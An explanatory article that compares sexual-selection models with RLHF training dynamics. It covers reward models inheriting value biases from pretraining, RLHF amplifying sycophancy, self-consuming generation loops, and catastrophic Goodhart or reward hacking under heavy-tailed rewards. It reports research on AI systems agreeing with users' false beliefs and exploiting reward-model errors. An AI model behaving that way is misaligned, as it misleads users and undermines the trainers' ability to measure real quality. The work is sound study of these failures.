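In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak proposed that an animal can prefer something it has never encountered, because any system that learns to recognize one thing will also respond to others, sometimes more strongly. They demonstrated this with a small neural network that stood in for a female bird. It had a "retina" of 6 × 6 cells, a hidden layer of 10 cells and one output cell, which signalled whether she accepted the male. A procedure that mimicked natural selection trained the network to accept a crude picture of a bird with a long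 tail and to reject one with a shorter tail. The trained network responded even more strongly to a tail longer than any it had seen. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* reported that when Enquist and Arak let the males evolve too, their tails grew longer even though this reduced their survival.

Real animals behave similarly in some experiments. A pigeon that has learned to peck at one color and ignore a similar one may peck most at a third color, which differs even more from the ignored color than the one it learned to peck. Psychologists call this peak shift.

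However, Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, reports a failed attempt with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa to replicate the simulation using the same network design and bird images. In each of 10,000 generations, they tested 20 networks on 150 images each and made two copies of each of the ten best, with small random changes. The final networks accepted the correct bird 98.1% of the time and the short-tailed one 2.6% of the time. They also often accepted a longer tail, but significantly less often than the correct one. Kamo also tried tails of fractional length, in case the peak had shifted only slightly, and the response was still highest at exactly the length used in training.

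Enquist and Arak had not described their procedure in detail, so Kamo could only guess why the results differed. Enquist and Arak might have stopped training too early or selected networks less efficiently. The choice of random images that the networks learned to reject also affected the results. Kamo varied several of these conditions but found no convincing case in which networks preferred an unfamiliar image to the correct one. If poor training explains the exaggerated preference, the preference should shrink as learning continues.

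Other critics objected that such simple networks might not behave like real nervous systems. Endler and Basolo replied that the networks only need to show that preferences for new traits can arise as by-products, and that more complex systems should have more of them. *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) later reported some support for the second point from simulations in which receivers with larger artificial retinas were, on average, easier to manipulate.

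The same work gives an explanation of hidden preferences that doesn't depend on peak shift. In its model, a male is either present or absent, and a female decides how much effort x to invest in reproduction. If he is present, his payoff is x and hers is x − x², so her best choice is 0.5, while he always gains from more effort. He can have any of several appearances, and she has a separate response to each. If only one appearance is possible, her effort stays close to 0.5. With two or more, the population never settles, and the average effort rises with the number of appearances.

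This happens because selection cannot act on a female's response to an appearance that no male has. Those responses drift at random, some of them above 0.5. When a mutation gives a male one of those appearances, he does well and his descendants spread. Selection then brings the females' response back down, but by that time their responses to other unused appearances have drifted.

Enquist and colleagues repeated the simulation with a neural network as the female. Some manipulation remained, though less than before, because a network responds to similar appearances in similar ways. After 150,000 generations they split the run in two, stopping the females' evolution in one branch and the males' in the other. The males in the first branch became better at manipulating the females, and the females in the second reached the optimal effort. Rice had found something comparable in fruit flies in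 1996. He prevented females from evolving, and within 30 to 40 generations the males were more successful at mating and fathering offspring, while the females they mated with died at higher rates.

A fixed reward model is like the females that could not evolve, and retraining it on accurate new labels is like letting them evolve again. When the simulation let the females evolve again, the result was a chase in which particular signals came and went, and no preference grew without limit. Selection kept pulling the females back to a stable interest of their own, 0.5. In RLHF, raters with steady and accurate opinions would provide the same kind of stable target.

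Another of Kamo's simulations is closer to retraining without such an anchor. In each generation, a new network with random weights learned to prefer the current signal. Kamo then showed it that signal and a mutated version, and the next generation inherited whichever did better. The signals became more exaggerated than in a version where the networks' recognition was inherited. Because each new network learned from the current signal, its target could move as the signal changed. A reward model learns from comparisons and isn't simply taught that current answers are correct, so the analogy holds only to the extent that new labels favor what the policy already does.

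### Telling the two processes apart

Biologists have to infer an extinct fish's mate preferences from living species, as *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* (2023) explains, and the inference depends on the family tree. By 1996 there were four competing trees for the swordtails' genus, *Xiphophorus*. Some researchers think its common ancestor already had at least parts of a sword. If so, the swordless *Xiphophorus* species may have lost the sword and kept the preference, and their preference would not show whether it evolved before the sword. *Priapella* is better evidence because it lies outside the genus, although the capacity to grow such fin extensions may be older still.

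Even a correct evolutionary tree might not show whether the trait or the preference came first. Endler and Basolo point out that if both evolve quickly compared with the rate at which species split, every living species will have a matching trait and preference. Sensory bias then leaves the same pattern as Fisher's process. Endler and Basolo conclude that the order can be recovered only when the rates of evolution are favorable.

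Basolo's 1996 paper also allows that a trait may first spread through an existing bias, after which Fisher's process strengthens the preference. Frame and Servedio modelled this second step. In their model, conspicuous males are easier than other males for females to find and for predators to catch. They then introduced a gene that strengthens females' preference for conspicuous males, with no direct cost or benefit to the females who carry it. In a single population, the gene's frequency rose by no more than 0.25 percentage points in 10,000 generations.

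The gene barely spreads because one type of male soon almost disappears. When nearly all males are alike, choosing among them does little to associate the preference gene with the preferred trait. Of the more complex habitats that Frame and Servedio tried, only one let the strength of preference evolve. It had two islands that favored different males, with limited migration between them, which kept both types common. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, whose model allowed preferences to strengthen without limit, but only over thousands of generations. A sensory bias can in theory turn into a runaway, but the models suggest that this second step is usually very weak.

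The sensory bias hypothesis assumes that selection on feeding also changes mating preferences, because both depend on the same senses. Fuller (2009) tested this in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* by selecting simulated neural networks to prefer red food to yellow or blue food, then measuring their preferences among red, yellow and blue males. The effects on mate preferences were small and inconsistent. Selection on feeding could influence the initial mate preference, but the two preferences could still evolve separately afterwards. Sharing a sensory system therefore does not guarantee a strong or lasting bias.

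### Preferences that reward models inherit

A reward model begins as a pretrained language model, and its scores can reflect that model as well as the comparisons it later learns from. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced a way to look for the pretrained model's influence. The researchers had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

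Among ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens. One developer had built reward models on both Gemma and Llama with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

Most of the same group ran a larger follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, using 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The answers came from word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value: agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

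When asked about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked about the worst thing, so the models were not just giving high scores to familiar words. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

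The result was less clear for another word list, about moral values. Gemma models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama models did, both when asked about the best thing and when asked about the worst. This looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a judgement about what is good.

Three of the four Gemma reward models had 27 billion parameters, while the Llama ones had 3 to 8 billion, so the comparison could partly reflect size. Christian and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities that the original language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the agency and communion nouns. They found the same split in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so the difference existed before reward model training.

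They next treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right, much as DPO does. A plain ratio of probabilities gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by how likely the token is:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. To test the score, they finetuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score picked out all ten. When they compared ordinary Gemma with Llama on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally widened with model size.

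### How long the inherited preference lasts

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using identical data and settings, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' preferences was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stopped narrowing. The comparisons weakened the inherited preferences but did not remove them.

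Training on more comparisons reduced the difference between the Gemma and Llama reward models. Christian and colleagues varied the number from 13,000 to 106,000 and estimate that it takes about 100,000 or more to counter the difference. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than Gemma did, and the gap between it and the Llama model persisted at 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another group still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities and may also have preserved its preferences.

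This evidence covers only single-word answers and a few dimensions of value, and the study did not train policies against the reward models. But it shows that reward models trained on identical comparisons can end up with different preferences. Comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the scores for the rest depend on how the model generalizes. For instance, pairs in which 300-word answers beat 200-word ones don't determine how a 1,000-word answer should score. The females' responses in Enquist and colleagues' simulations could drift for the same reason, because selection didn't test them, but in reward models the base model pushes the untested scores in a consistent direction.

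An inherited preference can have a large effect even if it never grows. Developers may well build the policy and the reward model from the same base, so that both start out favoring the same answers. Suppose a Gemma policy gives communion answers 60% of the time and a Llama policy 40%, and that the Gemma reward model favors communion by 0.1 while the Llama reward model disfavors it by 0.1. At β = 10, one full round takes the Gemma policy to 80% and the Llama policy to 20%, widening the difference from 20 percentage points to 60. The KL penalty does not correct for the original preference, because it holds each policy close to the base model that the preference came from.

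The strength of the preference in later rounds depends partly on which model each new reward model is trained from. If developers always return to the same pretrained base and use about the same number of comparisons, the inherited part of the preference should return at about the same strength each time, however the policy has changed. Its contribution to the coupling k is then close to zero, as in the simplest version of sensory bias. If they instead train each new reward model from the latest policy, the inherited part could grow, because reinforcement learning has made the favored words more probable, and Christian and colleagues traced reward models' preferences to such differences in probability. That would make k positive even if the raters' opinions stayed the same. Their experiments don't show how large this effect would be, because they trained each reward model only once, from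 an unmodified base.

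## Proofs for a reward model that stays fixed

If every round uses the same reward model, the coupling k is zero and runaway growth is impossible, as in the simplest version of sensory bias. A feature can still spread to nearly every answer. Exact results describe how far and how fast it spreads under idealized training, which reaches the best possible policy in every round.

### One round of optimization

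The best policy after one round is the one given earlier:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to calculate the effect of one round on any feature. Its main example is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a false belief the user has expressed.

Let g(y) be the amount of the feature in answer y. For length, g is the number of words. For "notably", it is 1 if the answer contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The new policy's average of g equals the reference policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Since Z is the reference policy's average of e^(βr), subtracting the old average of g leaves

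change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the reference policy. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have higher values of e^(βr), and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

A habit can become more common in a policy's answers even if the reward model has no preference for it, because the reason the habit is associated with reward makes no difference. Suppose a reward model gives long answers higher scores, and long answers contain the word "notably" more often, but the word itself has no effect on the score. The word will then spread along with length. Experimenters who gave this reward model pairs of answers that differ only in the word would find no difference in score.

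For a yes/no feature, let p be its share of answers before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among answers with the feature and m₀ the average among answers without it. Then

change in p = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

which amounts to multiplying the feature's odds by m₁/m₀. When optimization is weak, this is approximately

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

If "notably" starts with a 2% share and the gap is 0.1, the approximation gives a rise of 0.20 percentage points at β = 1, and the exact rise is 0.21 points. At β = 10, the approximation gives 2.0 points, but the exact rise is 3.3.

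The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes/no feature and plays the same role as the trait variance G in Lande's model. It is 25 times as large when p is 50% as when p is 1%. A policy that almost always corrects a user's mistake therefore has little sycophancy for training to amplify, however large the reward gap is.

Under strong optimization, the average gap can wrongly predict whether a feature spreads or declines. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few very high scores outweigh the average. Suppose every answer with "notably" scores 1. Of the answers without it, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3, for an average of only 0.03. If 10% of answers contain the word at the start, one round raises the share to 20% at β = 1 but only to 14% at β = 2. At β = 3, one round cuts it to less than 3%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few answers that score 3. A feature with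 a lower average score can also spread because a few answers with it score extremely well. Predicting amplification from a difference in averages therefore requires checking the top of the score distribution too.

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. The change in the average of g is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. This formula depends on the scores only through the ranking of answers, so a top answer that leads by 0.1 has the same effect as one that leads by 10.

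### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the raters. When the user's prompt states a false belief, the comparisons that matter are the mixed pairs, as with "notably". Here, a mixed pair has one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The raters' bias is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins a mixed pair. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and there are enough comparisons, the reward gap equals this bias.

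An average of log-odds can be negative even if agreeing answers win most of the time. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, while the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 57% of mixed pairs, but the reward gap is −0.08. Someone who only counted wins would expect this reward model to make the policy more sycophantic, but weak optimization against it would make the policy less sycophantic.

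Real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is then at least

bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is one percentage point, the subtracted term is 0.11. That is already more than the 0.1 bias for "notably". For preferences this weak, the theorem can't guarantee that the reward model will even favor the same side as the raters. In one of their constructed examples, the raters' bias is 0.32 and the fitted gap is −0.07.

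Raters may favor agreement with a false belief because they find agreement more supportive or because they hold the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person is more likely to hold the false belief.

### Measurements of sycophancy

They did measure reward gaps, in three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or objects to the model's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and to correct the user.

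The reward models usually scored correction higher, but the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to a reply. Some of the measured gap may come from style, because an instruction to support the user can also change an answer's tone, confidence and length. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment.

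They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change by sampling answers from a different language model and using the reward model to pick the best of N. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a gap measured on one model's answers also holds for another's. The experiment didn't test the link from raters to the gap, since it didn't involve raters' choices.

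A version of the second language model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the version before PPO. This fits the theory less well, because the measured gap favored correction on most prompts. The prompts where it favored sycophancy may have had larger gaps, or p may have been closer to 1/2 on them, making p(1 − p) larger. The PPO training may also have used a reward model with a different bias.

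The theory suggests a way to block amplification, which is to subtract a constant λ from the reward of every answer with the feature:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

with λ = 0 if m₁ is no larger than m₀. This returns the feature to exactly the share it had before training. Of all the policies that don't increase the feature, the resulting one is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would give. For "notably", λ is 0.1, the reward gap itself.

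A separate λ for every prompt would require too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value that holds sycophancy steady on average. Developers would still have to know about the feature in advance and detect it reliably. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy in training may find forms of it that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman tried something similar in 2024 and found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

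### Repeated selection

Training generators on the outputs people pick as their favorites can, over many rounds, have the same effect as strong reinforcement learning. Image generators such as Midjourney show a user several versions of an image, and the user chooses one to enlarge. The chosen images can become training data for later generators. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this loop. In each round the user sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. The next generator learns to imitate the picks.

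When K is very large, one round multiplies each sample's probability by e^r and rescales. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), which is exactly what one round of RLHF from the original model would give with a KL coefficient of 1/t, or an optimization strength of β = t. Without anyone training a reward model or choosing β, twenty rounds of selecting preferred samples have the same effect as one round of RLHF at β = 20.

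The process is slower when K is small. Suppose a feature starts in 1% of samples and has a reward gap of 0.5, so it wins 62% of otherwise equal pairs. If users choose between two samples at a time, the feature reaches 8% after ten rounds and needs 22 rounds to reach 60%. If they choose among a very large number, it reaches 60% after ten rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

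(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward that the original model's samples can earn. The more the samples differ in reward, the faster the average must rise. But selection removes those differences, so the variance shrinks towards zero and the process stops once nearly all samples have the highest reward. Samples that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. In theory, then, features that have nothing to do with reward survive, although policies in real training can lose variety for other reasons.

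Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this by repeatedly retraining an image generator that had learned from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round it generated 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, airplanes took over within ten rounds, as intended. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward did not refer to any particular class, but the proportions of the ten classes still kept drifting apart because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. This is the same effect that makes "notably" spread along with length.

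Mixing in data from the original source limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the reference distribution stays bounded if users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of images users choose from (so less than a quarter when K is four). When they trained on one-third picks and two-thirds real images, the class proportions stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

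Drift can be large even when it is bounded. For the same feature, with a starting share of 1%, a gap of 0.5 and very large K, the share levels off at 2.6% if picks make up half of the training data, 26% if they make up 70%, and 75% if they make up 90%. The jump occurs because each round multiplies a rare feature's share among the picks by about 1.65. Once picks make up more than about 61% of the data (1/1.65), this outweighs the dilution, and the feature grows until it is common enough for its growth to slow.

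Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the model to a mixture of people with different preferences, such as when a competitor pays some users to choose badly. The ordinary users' average reward still rises if e^r computed from their rewards covaries positively with e^r computed from the other group's rewards. If the covariance is negative, the increase is no longer guaranteed, and adding real data does not by itself restore the guarantee. A minority's labels can therefore help or hinder a feature, depending on what else that minority likes.

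### Fixed, moving and blended references

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with a moving reference. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that several rounds, each with the previous round's policy as its reference, have the same optimum as one round from the original policy with the KL coefficient divided by the number of rounds. They study rewards from automatic checks of mathematics and code, but the proof doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Ten rounds at β = 10 therefore amount to one round at β = 100.

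The table shows the percentage of answers with a given feature, starting from 1%, when β × reward gap stays at 0.5. In the middle column, the reference is a blend of the original policy and the previous one, with a weight of 0.1 on the original.

| Round | Fixed reference | Blended reference | Moving reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
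| 10 | 1.6 | 20.8 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 44.9 | 99.6 |
| Limit | 1.6 | 60.0 | 100 |

With a fixed reference, the strength of the preference determines where the feature levels off. With a moving reference, it determines only how long the feature takes to spread. The number of rounds needed to get from a share of p to 50% is

log((1 − p)/p) / (β × reward gap)

which is about 9 rounds in this example. If the gap were a tenth as large, it would take about 92 rounds, but the feature would end up in nearly every answer all the same. The trait in Roff and Fairbairn's simulations without natural selection behaved similarly.

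A very rare habit may escape amplification because it never appears in the sampled answers. Shu and colleagues point out that training on a set of sampled answers can't raise the probability of an answer outside that set, however long the training continues. If a habit appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers to a prompt, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. The formulas apply to such a habit only on average, if at all.

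Developers have practical reasons to move the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run for reasoning in which the KL penalty came to dominate and the policy changed less and less. The developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, and the policy kept improving. A fixed reference should cause this kind of slowdown near its optimum, and removing the slowdown lets unwanted features start growing again along with wanted ones. In theory, resetting the reference and gradually lowering the KL coefficient lead to the same optimum, but real training runs with the same optimum can still end up with different policies. In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resets worked better, and the reward model was more accurate on the policies they produced.

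The blended reference comes from *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which penalizes distance from both the original policy, π₀, and the current one, πₜ. If α is the weight on the original, each round's effective reference is proportional to π₀^α × πₜ^(1−α). A round then adds β × reward gap to the feature's log-odds but removes a fraction α of the rise so far. The two effects balance when the total rise is (β × reward gap)/α. Any positive α therefore limits the rise, but at α = 0.1 the limit equals the rise that a fully moving reference produces in ten rounds.

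He and colleagues also found that loosening the tie to the original policy improved results. In helpfulness tests judged by another language model, two versions of PPO with the double penalty beat the original model in 88% and 90% of comparisons, against 81% for standard PPO. A developer who looked only at those win rates would choose the looser reference and might not notice what other changes in the policy it allowed.

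### When rewards have heavy tails

All these formulas assume that Z, the reference policy's average of e^(βr), is finite. It isn't if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can then fail completely. It treats reward as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error. If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

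Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original policy, raises the average reward by more than 10 at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the original. If one answer in 100,000 instead scores above a million, the average still rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

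A policy that has barely moved can't have improved much in true quality, unless quality is heavy-tailed too. It gets an enormous reward while being no better than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Catastrophic Goodhart would look very different from the spread of "notably", because nearly all answers would stay the same.

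The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them, because a policy can't learn from a one-in-a-billion answer it never samples. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, which leaves room for real improvement.

One remedy is to cap the reward, although a cap can cause problems if very large rewards are sometimes deserved. Another is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for the first policy and 18.4 for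 the second, so the more extreme policy receives the larger penalty. In their experiments, the change also kept the reward more closely in line with a more trustworthy score.

Reward models in use may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence would be more than 13. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so this doesn't rule out extreme scores among the rest.

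Light tails alone do not make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit if quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit. But in 2023 experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that quality eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

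Even a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality can fail in this way. In a case adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for answers within one standard deviation of the average it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores go almost entirely to answers in this middle range that have large positive errors. However strongly training optimizes for reward, the policy's average quality ends up at most one standard deviation above where it began.

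## Conditions for runaway when the reward model is retrained

Once developers retrain the reward model on the policy's new answers, the coupling k can be nonzero. The outcome then depends on how much each increase in the feature raises the preference and how much each increase in the preference raises the feature.

### A model with two variables

The model in this section is an illustration devised for this reference, not a published result. It combines the exact solution for one round with the definition of k.

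Let x be the rise in the feature's log-odds since training began. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a rise of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7.) Let d be the reward gap of the first reward model, and let k be the coupling per unit of log-odds. A reward model that learns from the answers of a policy at x then has the gap

gap = d + k × x

With a fixed reference, each round sets the total rise to β × gap, so

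next x = βd + βk × x

Each increase in x is βk times the one before. If βk is between 0 and 1, the increases shrink and x levels off at βd/(1 − βk). If βk is 1 or more, the increases never shrink and x grows without limit.

With a moving reference, each round adds β × gap to the rise so far:

next x = βd + (1 + βk) × x

Any positive coupling k now makes x diverge. If k is zero, x still rises by the same amount every round. x levels off only if k is negative and βk is above −2, and it settles where the gap is zero.

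The table shows the percentage of answers with the feature, starting from 1%, when βd = 0.5. The multiplier is the number that multiplies x in each round.

| | Multiplier 0.8 | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| βk if the reference is fixed | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 |
| βk if the reference moves | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Round 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Round 5 | 5.1 | 11.0 | 17.6 |
| Round 10 | 8.6 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
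| Round 20 | 10.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Limit | 11.0 | 100 | 100 |

Each column is consistent with two different histories of the preference. The first column could result from a fixed reference and a gap that grows to five times its original size, or from a moving reference and a gap that shrinks to zero. Counting the feature is therefore not enough to tell whether the coupling is positive or negative.

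The blended reference of He and colleagues lies in between. If α is the weight on the original policy, the multiplier is 1 − α + βk, and the feature levels off only if βk is below α. At α = 0.1, a coupling of βk = 0.2 is enough to cause runaway, though the same coupling would do little harm with a fixed reference.

### How strong the coupling has to be

With a fixed reference, the first round raises the log-odds by βd, and retraining then widens the gap from d to d + βkd. So βk exceeds 1 only if the second reward model's gap is more than twice the first's. For "notably", the answer with the word would have to win more than 55% of matched pairs under the second reward model, up from 52.5% under the first.

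A change that small is hard to detect. Two samples of 1,000 pairs will differ by 25 wins or more about a quarter of the time by chance alone. With 10,000 pairs in each sample, chance would very rarely produce a difference of 2.5 percentage points or more.

Here β must be the effective value for a round of training, which an experimenter can estimate by dividing the first round's rise in log-odds by the reward gap. Wolf and colleagues' nominal value of 10,000 would put the threshold for k at 0.0001, but their training stops long before it reaches the exact solution.

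The model assumes that each reward model learns only from the latest comparisons. If it instead learns from all comparisons so far, with every mixed pair counting equally, the feature spreads more slowly. With a fixed reference and βk = 1.1, it reaches 9% after ten rounds instead of 97%, because the early comparisons keep the gap closer to d.

### Where the linear model breaks down

No gap can grow linearly forever. In the last column of the table, only about one answer in 80,000 lacks the feature by round 15. A typical set of comparisons would contain one or two such answers, far too few to measure a gap, so from then on x no longer describes anything observable.

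The coupling may also depend on the feature's share of answers rather than its log-odds. A rise from 0.01% to 0.03% is a full unit of log-odds, but no rater would notice it. Suppose the gap is d + c × share, with a fixed reference, βd = 0.5 and βc = 8. In this case, a feature that starts at 1% levels off at 1.9%. But if something else, such as a bad batch of finetuning data, raises its share above a tipping point of about 52%, the loop raises it further, to a second stable level of 98%. A weak preference for a rare feature would not start this kind of runaway, though it could sustain one that began for another reason.

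### What makes the coupling positive

Feedback can arise when developers build the next reward model from the current policy. If a fraction m of the policy's log-probabilities carries over into the new model's scores, a rise of x in the log-odds adds m × x to the reward gap, so k = m. At β = 10 with a fixed reference, any m above 0.1 would cause a runaway even if the raters' opinions never changed. Nobody has measured m for reward models that developers retrain from successive policies.

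Indirect evidence suggests that k could be positive. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six language models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics, and found that all of them favored their own output. When a model repeatedly revised its answers using its own feedback, the answers became more fluent, but the bias also grew. Accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. The experiment shows a model's judgments becoming less accurate as its own output accumulates. This is related to a positive k but does not measure it, because the models' weights did not change during the revisions.

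Raters may also come to like what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend the loop of Ferbach and colleagues, in which users pick their favorites and the next generator learns from the picks, by letting the users' tastes move. They cite earlier experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about. In their model, a vector w describes which features users like, and an output's reward is higher the more closely its own features line up with w. After each round,

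new w = (1 − a) × old w + a × average features of the new outputs

where a is the rate at which users adapt. (Wei and colleagues write β for this rate.)

If the generator trains only on users' picks, this loop has one end state for each kind of output, in which the generator produces only that kind and users like it best. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their theorem is much narrower than their introduction, which says lock-in happens to any item with even a slight advantage. When there are two kinds of output with unrelated features, users make standard Bradley–Terry choices, and each choice has very many options, the theorem guarantees lock-in only for a kind that already makes up more than 87.5% of outputs and that users already like nearly as much as they can.

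The same equations can instead suppress a rare feature. Let the two kinds be answers with and without "notably". Users' gap drifts towards the share of answers with the word minus the share without it, which is negative as long as the word is in the minority. Starting from a share of 2%, a gap of 0.1 and an adaptation rate of 0.1, the word rises to 2.2% in the first round. By then the gap is slightly below zero, and the word starts to decline. Familiarity of this kind could sustain a verbal habit once most answers had it, but would tend to eliminate a new one.

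### What makes it zero or negative

Independent raters with steady opinions keep k at zero. This prevents a runaway but not saturation, because if the raters slightly prefer "notably", each new set of labels will reflect that preference.

Raters who tire of a feature as it spreads make k negative. Raters who have an ideal level in mind, say 400 words, also make k negative, because they prefer longer answers when most are too short and shorter answers once most are too long. Labels from either kind of rater can limit how far a feature spreads, even with a moving reference, as long as the answers still vary.

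Retraining can also correct too strongly. With a fixed reference, βd = 0.5 and βk = −1.5, x goes 0.5, −0.25, 0.88, −0.81, and the swings keep growing. Shorter rounds fix this. If each round starts from the last policy and covers only a fraction s of the distance to the optimum, the multiplier becomes 1 − s(1 − βk), which is between 0 and 1 for a small enough s whenever βk is below 1. If βk is above 1, the multiplier stays above 1 for every s, so shorter rounds only delay a runaway.

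### Predictions that change what they predict

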